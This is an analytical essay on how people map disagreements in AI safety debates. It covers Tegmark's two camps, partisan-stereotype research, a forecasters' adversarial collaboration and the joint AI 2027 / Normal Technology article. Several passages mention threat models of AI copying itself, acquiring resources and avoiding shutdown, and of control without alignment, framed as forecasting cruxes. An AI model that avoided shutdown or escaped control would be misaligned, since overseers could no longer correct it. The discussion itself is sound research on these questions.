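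Neither camp could easily accept the usual labels. "Near term" suggests that people who study discrimination are shortsighted, although discrimination will be around for a long time. "Safety", if it refers only to extinction, implies that a wrongful arrest caused by faulty software isn't a safety problem. "Ethics" implies that the other side has none, though concern for future generations is an ethical position. A mapmaker could name the camps after the belief that divides them, such as "AI may escape control" and "AI will not escape control", and list people who worry about both bias and extinction under the first.

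Much of what each camp says about the other is about its motives. Some critics of Alignment argue that its members worry about extinction because, as a comfortable elite, they are unlikely to suffer from AI in any other way. Some supporters of Alignment have dismissed the concerns of Ethics as arguments about status. A map should attribute such claims to the people who make them, because the claims are better evidence of how the speaker sees the other camp than of what that camp believes.

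The most elaborate example is the label TESCREAL, an acronym for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, rationalism, cosmism, effective altruism and longtermism. Critics see these movements as the source of Alignment's ideas about advanced AI and the future of humanity. Some also say that all of Alignment's concerns are rooted in eugenics. According to Bristow and colleagues, researchers in Alignment have called this unfair. Others, including some outside Alignment, say the label treats distinct ideas as one, and that preventing an AI catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else its supporters believe.

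The complaint that the label runs different ideas together is only partly right. The paper describes the seven communities as distinct but overlapping, so a writer can use the label for their shared history without claiming that anyone belongs to all seven. The complaint does hold when a writer uses the label to predict what a person believes. If a researcher had a 0.8 probability of accepting each of the seven independently, she would have about a 21% chance (0.8^7) of accepting them all. In practice, people who accept one are probably more likely to accept the others, but only a survey could show how much more likely.

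The claim about eugenics, by contrast, concerns where ideas came from. Historians could test it with old texts, and members' approval or disapproval wouldn't settle it. Even if it were true, it wouldn't show that the risk is small. Nor would it show that a particular researcher's concern rests on anything eugenicists believed, which matters because a crux map has to record the researcher's present reasons.

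### Tegmark's two camps

In the October 2025 post *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, the physicist Max Tegmark divided the community into a Camp A that wants to "race to superintelligence safely" and a Camp B that doesn't want to race. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. Tegmark clearly belonged to Camp B, since he wrote the post partly to gather signatures for a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until developers can build it safely and the public wants it.

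According to Tegmark, people in Camp A typically argue that capitalism, China or a lack of regulation makes superintelligence inevitable, so their own company or country should build it first. He also said they tend to prefer voluntary commitments to binding safety standards. He put the argument about inevitability in quotation marks but didn't name anyone who had made it.

Some readers recognized themselves, including one who placed himself in Camp A "for all the reasons you listed". But another leaned toward Camp A for different reasons. This reader thought nobody had explained how governments could enforce a ban in the present political situation, and doubted that developers would get only one chance, because they could learn from systems that fall just short of superintelligence. A third had once wanted to build AI "before someone evil" did, but gave up that view after realizing how hard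 alignment is.

The difficulty of alignment was a crux for this former member, but Tegmark's list of Camp A's reasons doesn't mention it. The list does include the belief, held by some members, that superintelligence is inevitable. A reader who relied on the list would argue against that belief, when evidence about alignment might be more likely to change the members' plan.

Tegmark treated the statement as a convenient way to tell the camps apart. Leaders of AI companies had signed a shorter statement about extinction in 2023, but none of the heads of the leading American companies accepted his invitation to sign the new one. He acknowledged that the test wasn't perfect, since an employee at one company had told him that he would sign if he weren't afraid for his career. Readers described errors in the other direction:

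- A commenter who appeared to work at OpenAI supported "thoughtful regulations" but found the statement too vague, and feared that a prohibition would drive companies or countries to develop AI in secret.
- Someone who had signed the 2023 statement liked the new one's demand for safety but didn't want to make such a decision by popular vote, and gave the smallpox vaccine and seatbelt laws as examples of good things that the public had opposed.

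Neither gave inevitability as a reason for refusing. Tegmark could have inferred from a missing signature that a person disagreed with some part of the statement, but not which part. Another reader was annoyed that Tegmark didn't seem to understand a third position. This reader wanted people to try for global coordination and also prepare for a race, and thought that a relatively responsible company shouldn't stop by itself.

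One objection to Camp B's entry is less convincing. A reader complained that Tegmark hadn't separated people who never want superintelligence from those who would accept it once it was safe. Others replied that both groups now want to stop the race and would disagree only after it stopped. Tegmark was asking whether to race now, so he could reasonably group them together, though the difference would be central to a map of views on what should follow a halt.

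People soon applied Tegmark's labels to groups he hadn't described. A member of an online forum for effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, concluded that most of the movement was in Camp A. Another member replied with a poll of 39 forum users. Thirteen percent wanted nobody ever to build human-level AI, 26% wanted a pause now, and 21% wanted a pause if some specified event occurred. Only two people (5%) wanted to speed up development in a safe American laboratory. The first member answered that the movement's money and influence mattered more, and that the poll had reached hardly any prominent people. That criticism was reasonable, because volunteers on a forum can't represent a whole movement. But the first member had also changed the claim from what most members believe to what the powerful ones support, and anyone mapping the disagreement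 needs to specify which they mean.

The replies to Tegmark also show how quickly an entry can become outdated. In 2022, Aaronson wrote that the Orthodox saw limited value in public outreach, and Kokotajlo defended the view as reasonable. By 2025, a commenter who leaned toward Camp A understood Yudkowsky's plan as a call for a mass popular effort against AI. Aaronson may have been right at the time, but a reader relying on his list today would be surprised by the camp's campaigns.

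### Two plans and the question of sincerity

The post *Plan 1 and Plan 2* replaced Tegmark's camps with plans. Plan 1 is to get countries to stop the race, and Plan 2 is to make superintelligence go well even if the race continues. The author worked on Plan 1 but pointed out that people can support both, and that someone who thinks Plan 1 is hopeless can still agree it would be good if it worked. This fixes one fault in Tegmark's map, because people no longer have to belong to only one group.

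Among the people who work on Plan 2, the same author's post distinguishes those who sincerely want to help humanity from "Type 3" people, who want status and have convinced themselves that they must build superintelligence first because they will do it most safely. It doesn't name anyone of this type. If someone denies being one, the author can take the denial as more rationalization, so the entry is almost impossible to correct through author review.

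Commenters disagreed about how many people are sincere. One doubted that anyone sincerely belonged to the first group. Another reported taking people through the case that alignment is hard, one step at a time, and finding that they understood it and still didn't accept some of the steps. This commenter listed several beliefs on which such people differ from the pessimists:

- AI systems may be at least slightly kind to humans, which might be enough for people to survive.
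- Developers may be able to stop making systems more capable while the systems still accept correction.
- A long pause may become unstable, or may require a bureaucracy that does more harm than good.

A mapmaker can check these beliefs with members, unlike a guess about motives. The commenter admitted the evidence came only from people who were willing to talk. People who care mostly about status may be less willing, so the conversations show that sincere members exist but not how common they are.

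### What people get wrong about the other party

If the objectors are right, most of the disputed entries make the opposing camp look more extreme or more uniform than it is. Research on political parties gives reason to expect this. In March 2015, Ahler and Sood asked 1,000 Americans what percentage of each party's supporters belonged to groups that people associate with that party (*The Parties in our Heads*, 2017). On average, respondents thought that 38% of Republicans earned over $250,000 a year, when only about 2% did.

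The table compares the average estimates of the party's own supporters with those of the other party's supporters.

| Group | True share | Own party's estimate | Other party's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats who are black | 23.9% | 39.4% | 46.4% |
| Democrats in a labor union | 10.5% | 36.8% | 43.5% |
| Democrats who are gay, lesbian or bisexual | 6.3% | 29.0% | 38.2% |
| Democrats who are atheist or agnostic | 8.7% | 24.5% | 35.7% |
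| Republicans who earn over $250,000 | 2.2% | 33.3% | 44.1% |
| Republicans who are evangelical | 34.3% | 43.2% | 43.7% |
| Republicans who live in the South | 35.7% | 39.7% | 44.4% |
| Republicans aged 65 or over | 21.3% | 38.3% | 44.2% |

People overestimated the size of every group, and the other party's supporters overestimated by more. But the party's own supporters were badly wrong too. Republicans, for example, thought that a third of Republicans earned over $250,000.

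Ahler and Sood measured the error relative to the true share:

(estimated share − true share) / true share

By this measure, averaged over the four groups in each party, Democrats overestimated the Democratic groups by 214% and Republicans overestimated them by 306%. Democrats overestimated the Republican groups by 515%, which was 134 percentage points more than Republicans did. Most of that 515% comes from one group, for which Democrats guessed 44.1% when the truth is 2.2%, an error of about 1,900%. The errors for the other three groups range from about 24% to 108%.

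Percentage points give a steadier measure of the errors. Democrats' estimates about the Democratic groups were off by an average of 20 points, and Republicans' by 29. For the Republican groups, Republicans were off by 15 points and Democrats by 21. A party's own supporters thus made errors about 70% as large as their opponents did. Hostility between the parties can therefore explain only part of the problem, and a mapmaker who belongs to a camp may still describe it incorrectly.

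Ahler and Sood think the cause lies in how people picture groups. A trait becomes typical of a group in people's minds if it is much more common inside the group than outside it, or in other words if this ratio is high:

Pr(trait | member) / Pr(trait | non-member)

A trait can distinguish a camp and still be rare among its members. Suppose one in ten members of the halt camp believes that nobody will ever solve alignment, compared with one in 200 people outside it. The belief is 20 times as common in the camp, so it comes to mind easily when people think of the camp, even though 90% of members don't hold it. A mapmaker looking for what distinguishes the camps is looking for this kind of belief, and may forget to check how many members hold it.

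This mechanism makes a group seem more uniform than it is, because people attribute a trait of a few members to many. People may also exaggerate another group's uniformity because they hear about disagreements within their own group every day but meet the other group mainly as an opponent. A member of the halt camp knows which of her colleagues would accept a treaty with exceptions, but the frontier camp's members may all seem to her to agree with one another.

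It can also make a group seem more extreme. In Ahler and Sood's survey, people who misjudged the other party more also tended to think its supporters held more extreme views. When people were told the true shares, they came to see the other party's supporters as less extreme and felt less distant from them. This suggests a map could reduce misunderstanding by printing the share of a camp that holds each belief.

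For seven of the eight groups, the people who followed political news most closely had the most distorted estimates, possibly because they saw the most stereotypes in the media. Someone who reads every public argument about AI could likewise absorb each camp's caricature of the other.

However, these results concern who belongs to a party, not what its members believe. The evidence on beliefs is mixed. Imitations of opponents tended to be too extreme in the Dawes experiment and too mild in Yeomans's. Parties also have millions of supporters whom most people will never meet, while people mapping AI disagreement can often write to those they describe.

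### What would show the same pattern in AI maps

The disputes over AI maps can't show whether distortion is systematic. They attracted attention because someone objected, and people are more likely to object to an entry that makes them look extreme than to one that makes them look mild. A member of the frontier camp might not object to "we take every risk seriously" even if it flatters her. Most complaints would then be about entries that make a camp look too extreme, even if mapmakers made camps look too mild just as often.

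A better study would sample maps whether or not anyone had complained about them. Before reading the maps, the researchers would write a list of statements about each camp and mark which answer to each is more extreme. They would then ask each mapmaker what share of the camp accepts each statement, and ask a sample of members whether they accept it. The error is the mapmaker's estimate minus the actual share. If a mapmaker thinks 60% of the halt camp believes nobody will ever solve alignment, and 10% actually do, the error is +50 points.

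The sign of each error shows whether a mapmaker made the camp look more or less extreme. A mapmaker whose estimate is 20 points too high for one extreme statement and 20 points too low for another is inaccurate, but her average error is zero, so she hasn't made the camp look more extreme overall. Systematic exaggeration would appear as a positive average error across many mapmakers and statements.

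The study would also need mapmakers from both camps. The table gives two invented sets of average errors, in percentage points.

| Mapmaker's camp | Camp described | If each camp exaggerates the other | If the frontier camp is harder to describe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | Frontier | +15 | +15 |
| Halt | Halt | +5 | +5 |
| Frontier | Halt | +15 | +5 |
| Frontier | Frontier | +5 | +15 |

The first two rows are identical in both cases. Researchers who studied only mapmakers from the halt camp would see larger errors about the frontier camp than about the halt camp and might blame partisanship, even if frontier mapmakers described their own camp just as badly. Ahler and Sood avoided this problem by asking supporters of both parties about both parties.

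A mapmaker can get a camp's average right and still miss how widely its members differ, so exaggerated uniformity needs a separate measure. The researchers could ask the mapmaker for the range that covers the middle 80% of a camp's estimates of some probability. She might say that most of the frontier camp puts the chance of a workable treaty between 5% and 15%, when the members' own answers run from 1% to 40%. If mapmakers' ranges were too narrow for both camps, but more so for the opposing one, they would be exaggerating the other side's uniformity more than their own.

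## Maps of AI disagreement drawn by both sides together

In an adversarial collaboration, both camps draw the map together, so each can reject a bad description of itself before publication instead of only objecting afterward. People who disagree about AI have tried this at least twice. A group of forecasters searched for the questions that divided them, and writers with rival accounts of AI's future wrote a joint article about what they agreed on.

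### Forecasters who disagreed about catastrophe

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a project that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. The institute announced the report in a March 2024 forum post, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, and a journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, followed in 2025.

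The researchers recruited 11 skeptics from a forecasting tournament the institute held in 2022, where each had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing human extinction by 2100. Nine were superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record of predicting events, and two were experts in the subject. They also wanted 11 concerned participants who would probably put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. To find them, the researchers started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, then searched more widely. They looked for good collaborators on both sides, so neither group was a random sample of its camp.

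An existential catastrophe meant that humanity went extinct or collapsed beyond recovery. A collapse counted only if it began before 2100 and kept the world's population below one million, or its annual output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years.

Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. The two summarized each other's views and then looked for cruxes. Between calls, participants argued on an online forum. The skeptics also read essays making the case for concern. Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

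| Question | Concerned median | Skeptic median |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, first forecast | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same question, last forecast | 20% | 0.12% |
| Before 2100, AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years | 32% | 1% |
| By 2100, AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields | 88% | 90% |
| AI does severe harm within the next thousand years | 40% | 30% |
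| Year when AI displaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

The groups hardly moved toward each other, and the arguments caused even less of that movement than the table suggests. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them attributed the change to growing government and public attention to AI risk.

The thousand-year question asked whether AI would cause human extinction, misaligned AI would halve the population, or AI would push human well-being below 4 out of 10, so the groups' similar medians don't show that they feared the same outcome. They also expected the harm at different times. If the skeptics had spread their 30% evenly over the thousand years, only about 2% would have fallen before 2100. A mapmaker who wrote that skeptics think severe harm from AI is unlikely would misstate their view by leaving out "in this century."

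### How the researchers scored cruxes

The researchers and participants came up with about 250 possible cruxes. Every two weeks, the researchers turned roughly 11 of them into questions, nearly all about events by 2030, and participants spent about ten minutes forecasting each. Participants spent about an hour on each of four promising questions.

For every question, participants estimated the chance that the event, C, would happen, and the chance of an existential catastrophe, U, if it did. The researchers then worked out the chance of catastrophe if C did not happen, which has to satisfy

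P(U) = P(C) × P(U | C) + (1 − P(C)) × P(U | not C)

Suppose Alice gives catastrophe a 20% chance. She also gives a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will show it can copy itself and avoid shutdown. If it does, she would raise her forecast of catastrophe to 28%. If it doesn't, her forecast must fall to (0.20 − 0.35 × 0.28) / 0.65, or 15.7%.

One score, the value of information, measures how much a person expects the answer to change her forecast. Another, the value of discrimination, measures how much the answer should narrow the gap between two people's forecasts. An event that would completely change someone's mind can still score low if she is almost sure it won't happen.

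The best short-term crux, which was close to Alice's, was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance and the median skeptic 1%. Rosenberg and colleagues compared skeptics with concerned participants in pairs and expected the answer to narrow the median pair's gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. The report's abstract rounds this to 1 point out of roughly 20.

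Part of the reason is that someone who gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance would be inconsistent to expect more than a 10% chance of later raising that estimate to 1%, since a 10% chance of a 1% estimate already accounts for the full 0.1%. Participants also judged one question at a time, so nobody knows how far several surprising answers together would have moved them.

The two groups had mostly different cruxes. A leading crux for the concerned group was whether highly respected alignment researchers would change their views. The group's median forecast was 6% if they did and 32% if they didn't. The skeptics' top crux was whether superforecasters would change their views. Several commonly debated topics, including AI's effect on economic growth before 2030, had no value of information for the median member of either group. A mapmaker who listed growth as a crux because people often argue about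 it would have been wrong about most of these participants.

All of these are cruxes for a forecast, but they may not affect what people think should be done. One skeptic thought that government policy should be the same whether the chance of 60% of humanity dying was 1% or 25%, a range that covers the whole gap the project was trying to explain.

### Summaries that matched and forecasts that didn't

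At the end, participants named the three best arguments on each side. The researchers compared each group's account of its own arguments with the other group's account of them, and concluded that both groups could summarize their opponents well. They didn't ask either group to judge the other's summaries of its views, and during the project they didn't ask participants whether they felt understood. They did ask how satisfied participants were with the other group in general. Seven of the 11 skeptics were satisfied and one was dissatisfied. Among the concerned participants, six were satisfied and three were dissatisfied. Some people commented that the other group had misunderstood them.

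The summaries also had gaps. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's overview noticed that the skeptics' summary of the concerned group's case omitted the first argument on that group's list, that humanity will survive only if many things go right. This argument mirrors the skeptics' argument that extinction requires many things to go wrong. The concerned group's summary of the skeptics' case had no heading for the argument that 2100 is too soon, although the groups' median dates for AI displacing people were 405 years apart.

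These omissions aren't strong evidence of misunderstanding. Each person could name only three arguments, and the researchers sorted the answers under headings. They also asked for the best arguments, so a participant could have left out an argument she knew her opponents relied on because she thought it was weak. The researchers could have tested description alone by asking for the other side's most common arguments and having its members mark the answers.

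Rosenberg and colleagues also thought the two groups disagreed because the concerned group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, while the skeptics expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has. One reader objected that nobody knew whether the concerned participants reasoned this way about anything except AI. Another suggested that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to rely on theory. Both objections are reasonable, since the study covered only AI.

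Still, the project is good evidence that people can broadly agree on what each side thinks without agreeing on the forecast. A map may therefore be accurate even if it changes neither camp's forecast. A changed forecast also doesn't show that anyone understood the other side better, since some of these participants changed theirs because of the news.

### One side's map of a dispute

The other joint map grew out of two accounts of AI's future published within two weeks of each other in April 2025. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and others, predicts that AI will transform the world within about a decade, with progress accelerating once AI systems automate AI research. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) predicts that AI's effects will arrive gradually, as those of electricity did.

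*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a post by the *AI 2027* team at AI Futures Project, argues against six theses that it attributes to Narayanan and Kapoor. It quotes their essay at length under each thesis, so readers can compare the thesis with the original text.

| Thesis attributed to Narayanan and Kapoor | What they had written | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Once advanced AI exists, it will spread slowly | Slow spread will remain normal "in high-consequence tasks" | Fair, but broader than the sentence quoted |
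| AI progress has strict speed limits | Safety and the cost of experiments limit real-world applications, but AI methods might improve very fast | Right about applications, wrong about methods |
| Superintelligence is somewhere between meaningless and impossible | It is incoherent as people usually conceive of it | Fair |
| Control without alignment is enough to manage the risk | Alignment is useful, but defenses should focus on the places where attackers use AI | Mostly fair |
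| Speculative risks form a separate category that deserves low priority | Catastrophic misalignment is the most speculative risk, and research may show whether it is real | Half accurate, half inferred |
| Nobody should prepare for risks that aren't immediate | There is no need to envision a world beyond the one they describe | Confuses forecasting with preparing |

The thesis about speed limits is inaccurate because "progress" can mean several things. In the slides *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan distinguishes new methods from products, early adoption and the slower adaptation of society. The essay's argument was meant to hold even if methods improved arbitrarily fast.

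The low priority in the fifth thesis is the AI Futures Project's own inference. The post admits that Narayanan and Kapoor "make no explicit recommendations" on this, but the list of theses at the top has no such caveat, and many readers will remember only the list. According to the outline of *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor want policymakers to reduce uncertainty and make society resilient to catastrophic risks. Resilience means acting now to cope with surprises later, which also counts against the sixth thesis.

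The AI Futures Project was more careful about dates. Narayanan and Kapoor hadn't given any, so the team guessed, and said it was guessing, that the two meant something like the 50 to 100 years between industrialization and electrification.

The AI Futures Project also accused Narayanan and Kapoor of attacking a straw man. They had written that measures to stop AI from spreading might help contain a superintelligence but would concentrate the market. The project replied that it didn't want to ban open-source AI while leaving companies alone. But Narayanan and Kapoor don't attribute that plan to anyone in the passage it quotes.

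### How Narayanan and Kapoor say readers misread them

In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a guide to their essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They blamed some of the confusion on the word "normal", which readers had taken to mean mundane or predictable. A Jotwell reviewer who admired the phrase had also expected people to misinterpret it. Other readers had read the essay as a prediction that AI would stop improving, and interest in it surged when OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people. Narayanan and Kapoor found this strange, since they expect AI's effects to be gradual even if its abilities grow quickly.

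Narayanan and Kapoor thought the reply they attribute to Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, "mostly talks past us" and names the wrong cruxes. Alexander's side treats recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems make better AI systems, as the main point of disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor say it isn't a crux for them because the most important bottlenecks lie outside the systems. But they concede in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if such self-improvement happens, which makes it at least a partial crux for them.

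They also objected to the reply's reasoning about superintelligence. They had predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at forecasting elections. The AI Futures Project answered that there was no reason for evolution on the savanna to have produced the best possible forecasters. But the essay argues that biology doesn't limit human ability, because people's abilities depend on their tools, including AI. The team described the essay's conclusion fairly but rebutted a reason for it that the essay explicitly rejects.

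Their general complaint is overstated, though. The six theses describe their conclusions better than their reasons. In the guide, they write that superintelligence is "incoherent or impossible depending on how it is defined", which is very close to the third thesis, and that control without alignment doesn't seem particularly hard, which supports the fourth.

### What both sides signed

In November 2025, five authors from the two sides published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk with the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini. Carlini wrote the first draft from conversations with the others, who then rewrote it until they were satisfied that it represented their views. The idea came from a two-day workshop that July, where Carlini, Kapoor and Thomas Larsen of *AI 2027* looked together for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised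 to find none.

The article makes eleven claims that both sides share. It states three of them without reservations: that transparency and independent audits are beneficial, that governments need the expertise to follow AI, and that the spread of AI through the economy is generally good. The table lists the other eight. "Strong AGI" means AI that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and more cheaply.

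| Both sides signed | *AI 2027* authors | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|
| Before strong AGI, AI will be a normal technology | It might stop being normal somewhat earlier | No reservation |
| Strong AGI within a decade would not be normal | It will probably arrive by then | It would mean that their framework had failed |
| AI will soon match human experts on most existing benchmarks | Some benchmarks show how close AI is to automating AI research | High scores don't mean that the jobs are easy to automate |
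| AI may still fail at simple tasks in 2029 | These flaws will probably disappear within ten years | They will probably last much longer |
| AI will matter at least as much as the internet | More powerful AI will quickly follow and matter more than any earlier technology | AI will spread much as earlier technologies did |
| Nobody has solved alignment, and people shouldn't rely on it alone | Strong AGI will need it, because other controls will fail | Other controls will help manage AI's effects |
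| Current AI must not control critical systems | People might hand over some decisions after rigorous proof of safety | No reservation |
| A secret, rapid rise in AI's abilities would be dangerous | Self-improvement could cause one | Outside bottlenecks could prevent one |

Most of the six theses changed in the joint version. The claim that AI spreads slowly became a point of agreement, at least for the years before strong AGI. In the earlier post, the AI Futures Project had cited the habits of doctors, lawyers and programmers to argue that AI was already spreading abnormally fast. Three of its members later signed a statement that the spread would continue to be "fairly gradual". They may have changed their minds or used "normal" in a narrower sense than before. They don't explain which.

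The dispute over speed limits is now a clearer disagreement about whether self-improving AI would run into obstacles outside the laboratory. The argument about control now covers only very capable systems. Strong AGI, defined by what it can do, has largely replaced superintelligence, so there is no longer a need to settle whether the older concept makes sense.

The argument about speculative risks no longer appears, though nobody says it was resolved. Instead, the authors list policies that they think are sensible in any future. The sixth thesis is also missing, but Narayanan and Kapoor now say they expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least the next 50 years. The AI Futures Project had complained that it couldn't get a timeline from them, so this is a real gain in precision, though it isn't a date for strong AGI.

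### What joint authors may leave out

Every joint author can veto a sentence, so vague sentences are more likely to stay in than sharp ones. Suppose six authors each have a 0.8 chance of accepting a sharp claim and a 0.97 chance of accepting a vague one. If they decide independently, all six will accept the sharp claim with probability 0.8^6, or about 26%, and the vague one with probability 0.97^6, or about 83%.

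The *Asterisk* article has some sentences of this kind. It says that most benchmarks will likely fall soon, but when it gives dates, it says only that this is "possible" by 2027 or 2028. Its authors all expect that strong AGI will "probably" not arrive before 2029. Kokotajlo's median is 2030, so he could give a 40% chance of arrival before 2029, while someone who gave 1% could sign the same sentence. The article avoids misleading readers here because it prints the three *AI 2027* authors' medians (2030, 2033 and 2035) and says that they agree "only barely".

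Compromise can also bring back a misreading. In their September guide, Narayanan and Kapoor insisted that they weren't sorting technologies into normal and abnormal ones. Two months later, they signed on to headings stating that AI will be "a normal technology" before strong AGI and that strong AGI would not be one. They may have accepted this wording because it was easy to understand, even though it uses the distinction they had just rejected.

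Joint authors may settle on tests that matter little to either side. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, a paper from an adversarial collaboration between theories of consciousness, warns that looking for experiments on which every theory makes a prediction can lead to tests of peripheral claims. The AI forecasters may have had the same problem, because they needed questions that both groups could forecast and that would be resolved by 2030. Their strongest disagreements may be about much later events.

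A reader of the *Asterisk* article asked what evidence in the next two or three years would most change each side's mind. The article doesn't answer this, although its authors say they are working on measures that would help. It therefore describes each side's beliefs well but doesn't fully identify the cruxes.

The authors also speak only for themselves. Three people from *AI 2027* signed, and Alexander isn't among those the article names. Other people who expect rapid progress may reject half of the eleven claims, and a mapmaker would need to ask a sample of them to find out. People who think AI will matter less than the internet had no representative.

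Finally, joint authors are people willing to work with their opponents. The AI Futures Project had already called Narayanan and Kapoor "maybe 75% allies" in the post attacking their theses. Common ground between such friendly opponents is poor evidence of what a more hostile pair would agree on.

Research on scientists has the same problem. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, contacted 87 people who had worked on 18 adversarial collaborations. The 29 who replied came from 13 projects, all of which had led to a publication or were close to one. Nobody who had abandoned a project replied. Tetlock also co-wrote the AI forecasting report, and he and Clark have long promoted adversarial collaboration, so they weren't neutral about it.

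### Why the costs are worth bearing

Even with those reservations, the survey is encouraging. Most respondents found the work harder than an ordinary project, but when asked about personal conflict, they most often reported none. Most thought the result was better than their other work, and nobody thought it was worse. Twenty-seven of the 29 said they would do it again, though nine of them only under particular conditions.

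About a third said someone had changed their mind, a quarter said nobody had, and the rest gave more complicated answers. None said the results favored the opponent's theory over their own. As one put it, people don't change their minds much but "just open them a little wider." That would be disappointing if the aim were to settle the dispute, but mapping it requires less, because an opponent who refuses to change his mind can still correct a description of his views.

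The neutral arbiters also saw each team propose choices that would have led it to a confident conclusion, and then saw the other team's objections lead to more careful methods and more restrained claims. Restraint can make a joint text bland, but it also removes claims that only one side would have accepted.

The two maps of the *AI 2027* dispute show why it helps for both sides to draw a map together. The AI Futures Project had already debated its opponents several times and quoted them at length, but it still rebutted a reason they didn't hold. In the joint article, Narayanan and Kapoor could correct such errors before publication. Both sides also discovered that they disagreed little about the next few years, which a reader of the six theses would not have guessed. Policymakers can use that finding immediately, since both sides support the same rules on transparency and audits whether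 strong AGI is five years away or fifty.

Narayanan and Kapoor favor working this way because they find private conversations more useful than exchanging rebuttals. In private, they say, each side can ask "stupid questions", knowing that there will be editing before publication. One of the scientists in the survey likewise found the usual cycle of article, comment and reply more confrontational and less satisfying.

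The time required depends on what the collaborators attempt. If every forecaster had spent the median time for their group, the AI risk project would have taken about 1,200 hours, not counting the researchers' work. The *Asterisk* piece seems to have taken much less, since it built on conversations already under way and is only a few pages long.

Mapmakers can make mild wording less likely by asking each side to put a number beside every shared claim and to list the sentences it refused to sign. If the halt camp won't sign "alignment will take decades" because its members disagree among themselves, mapmakers can record that disagreement instead of leaving a blank.
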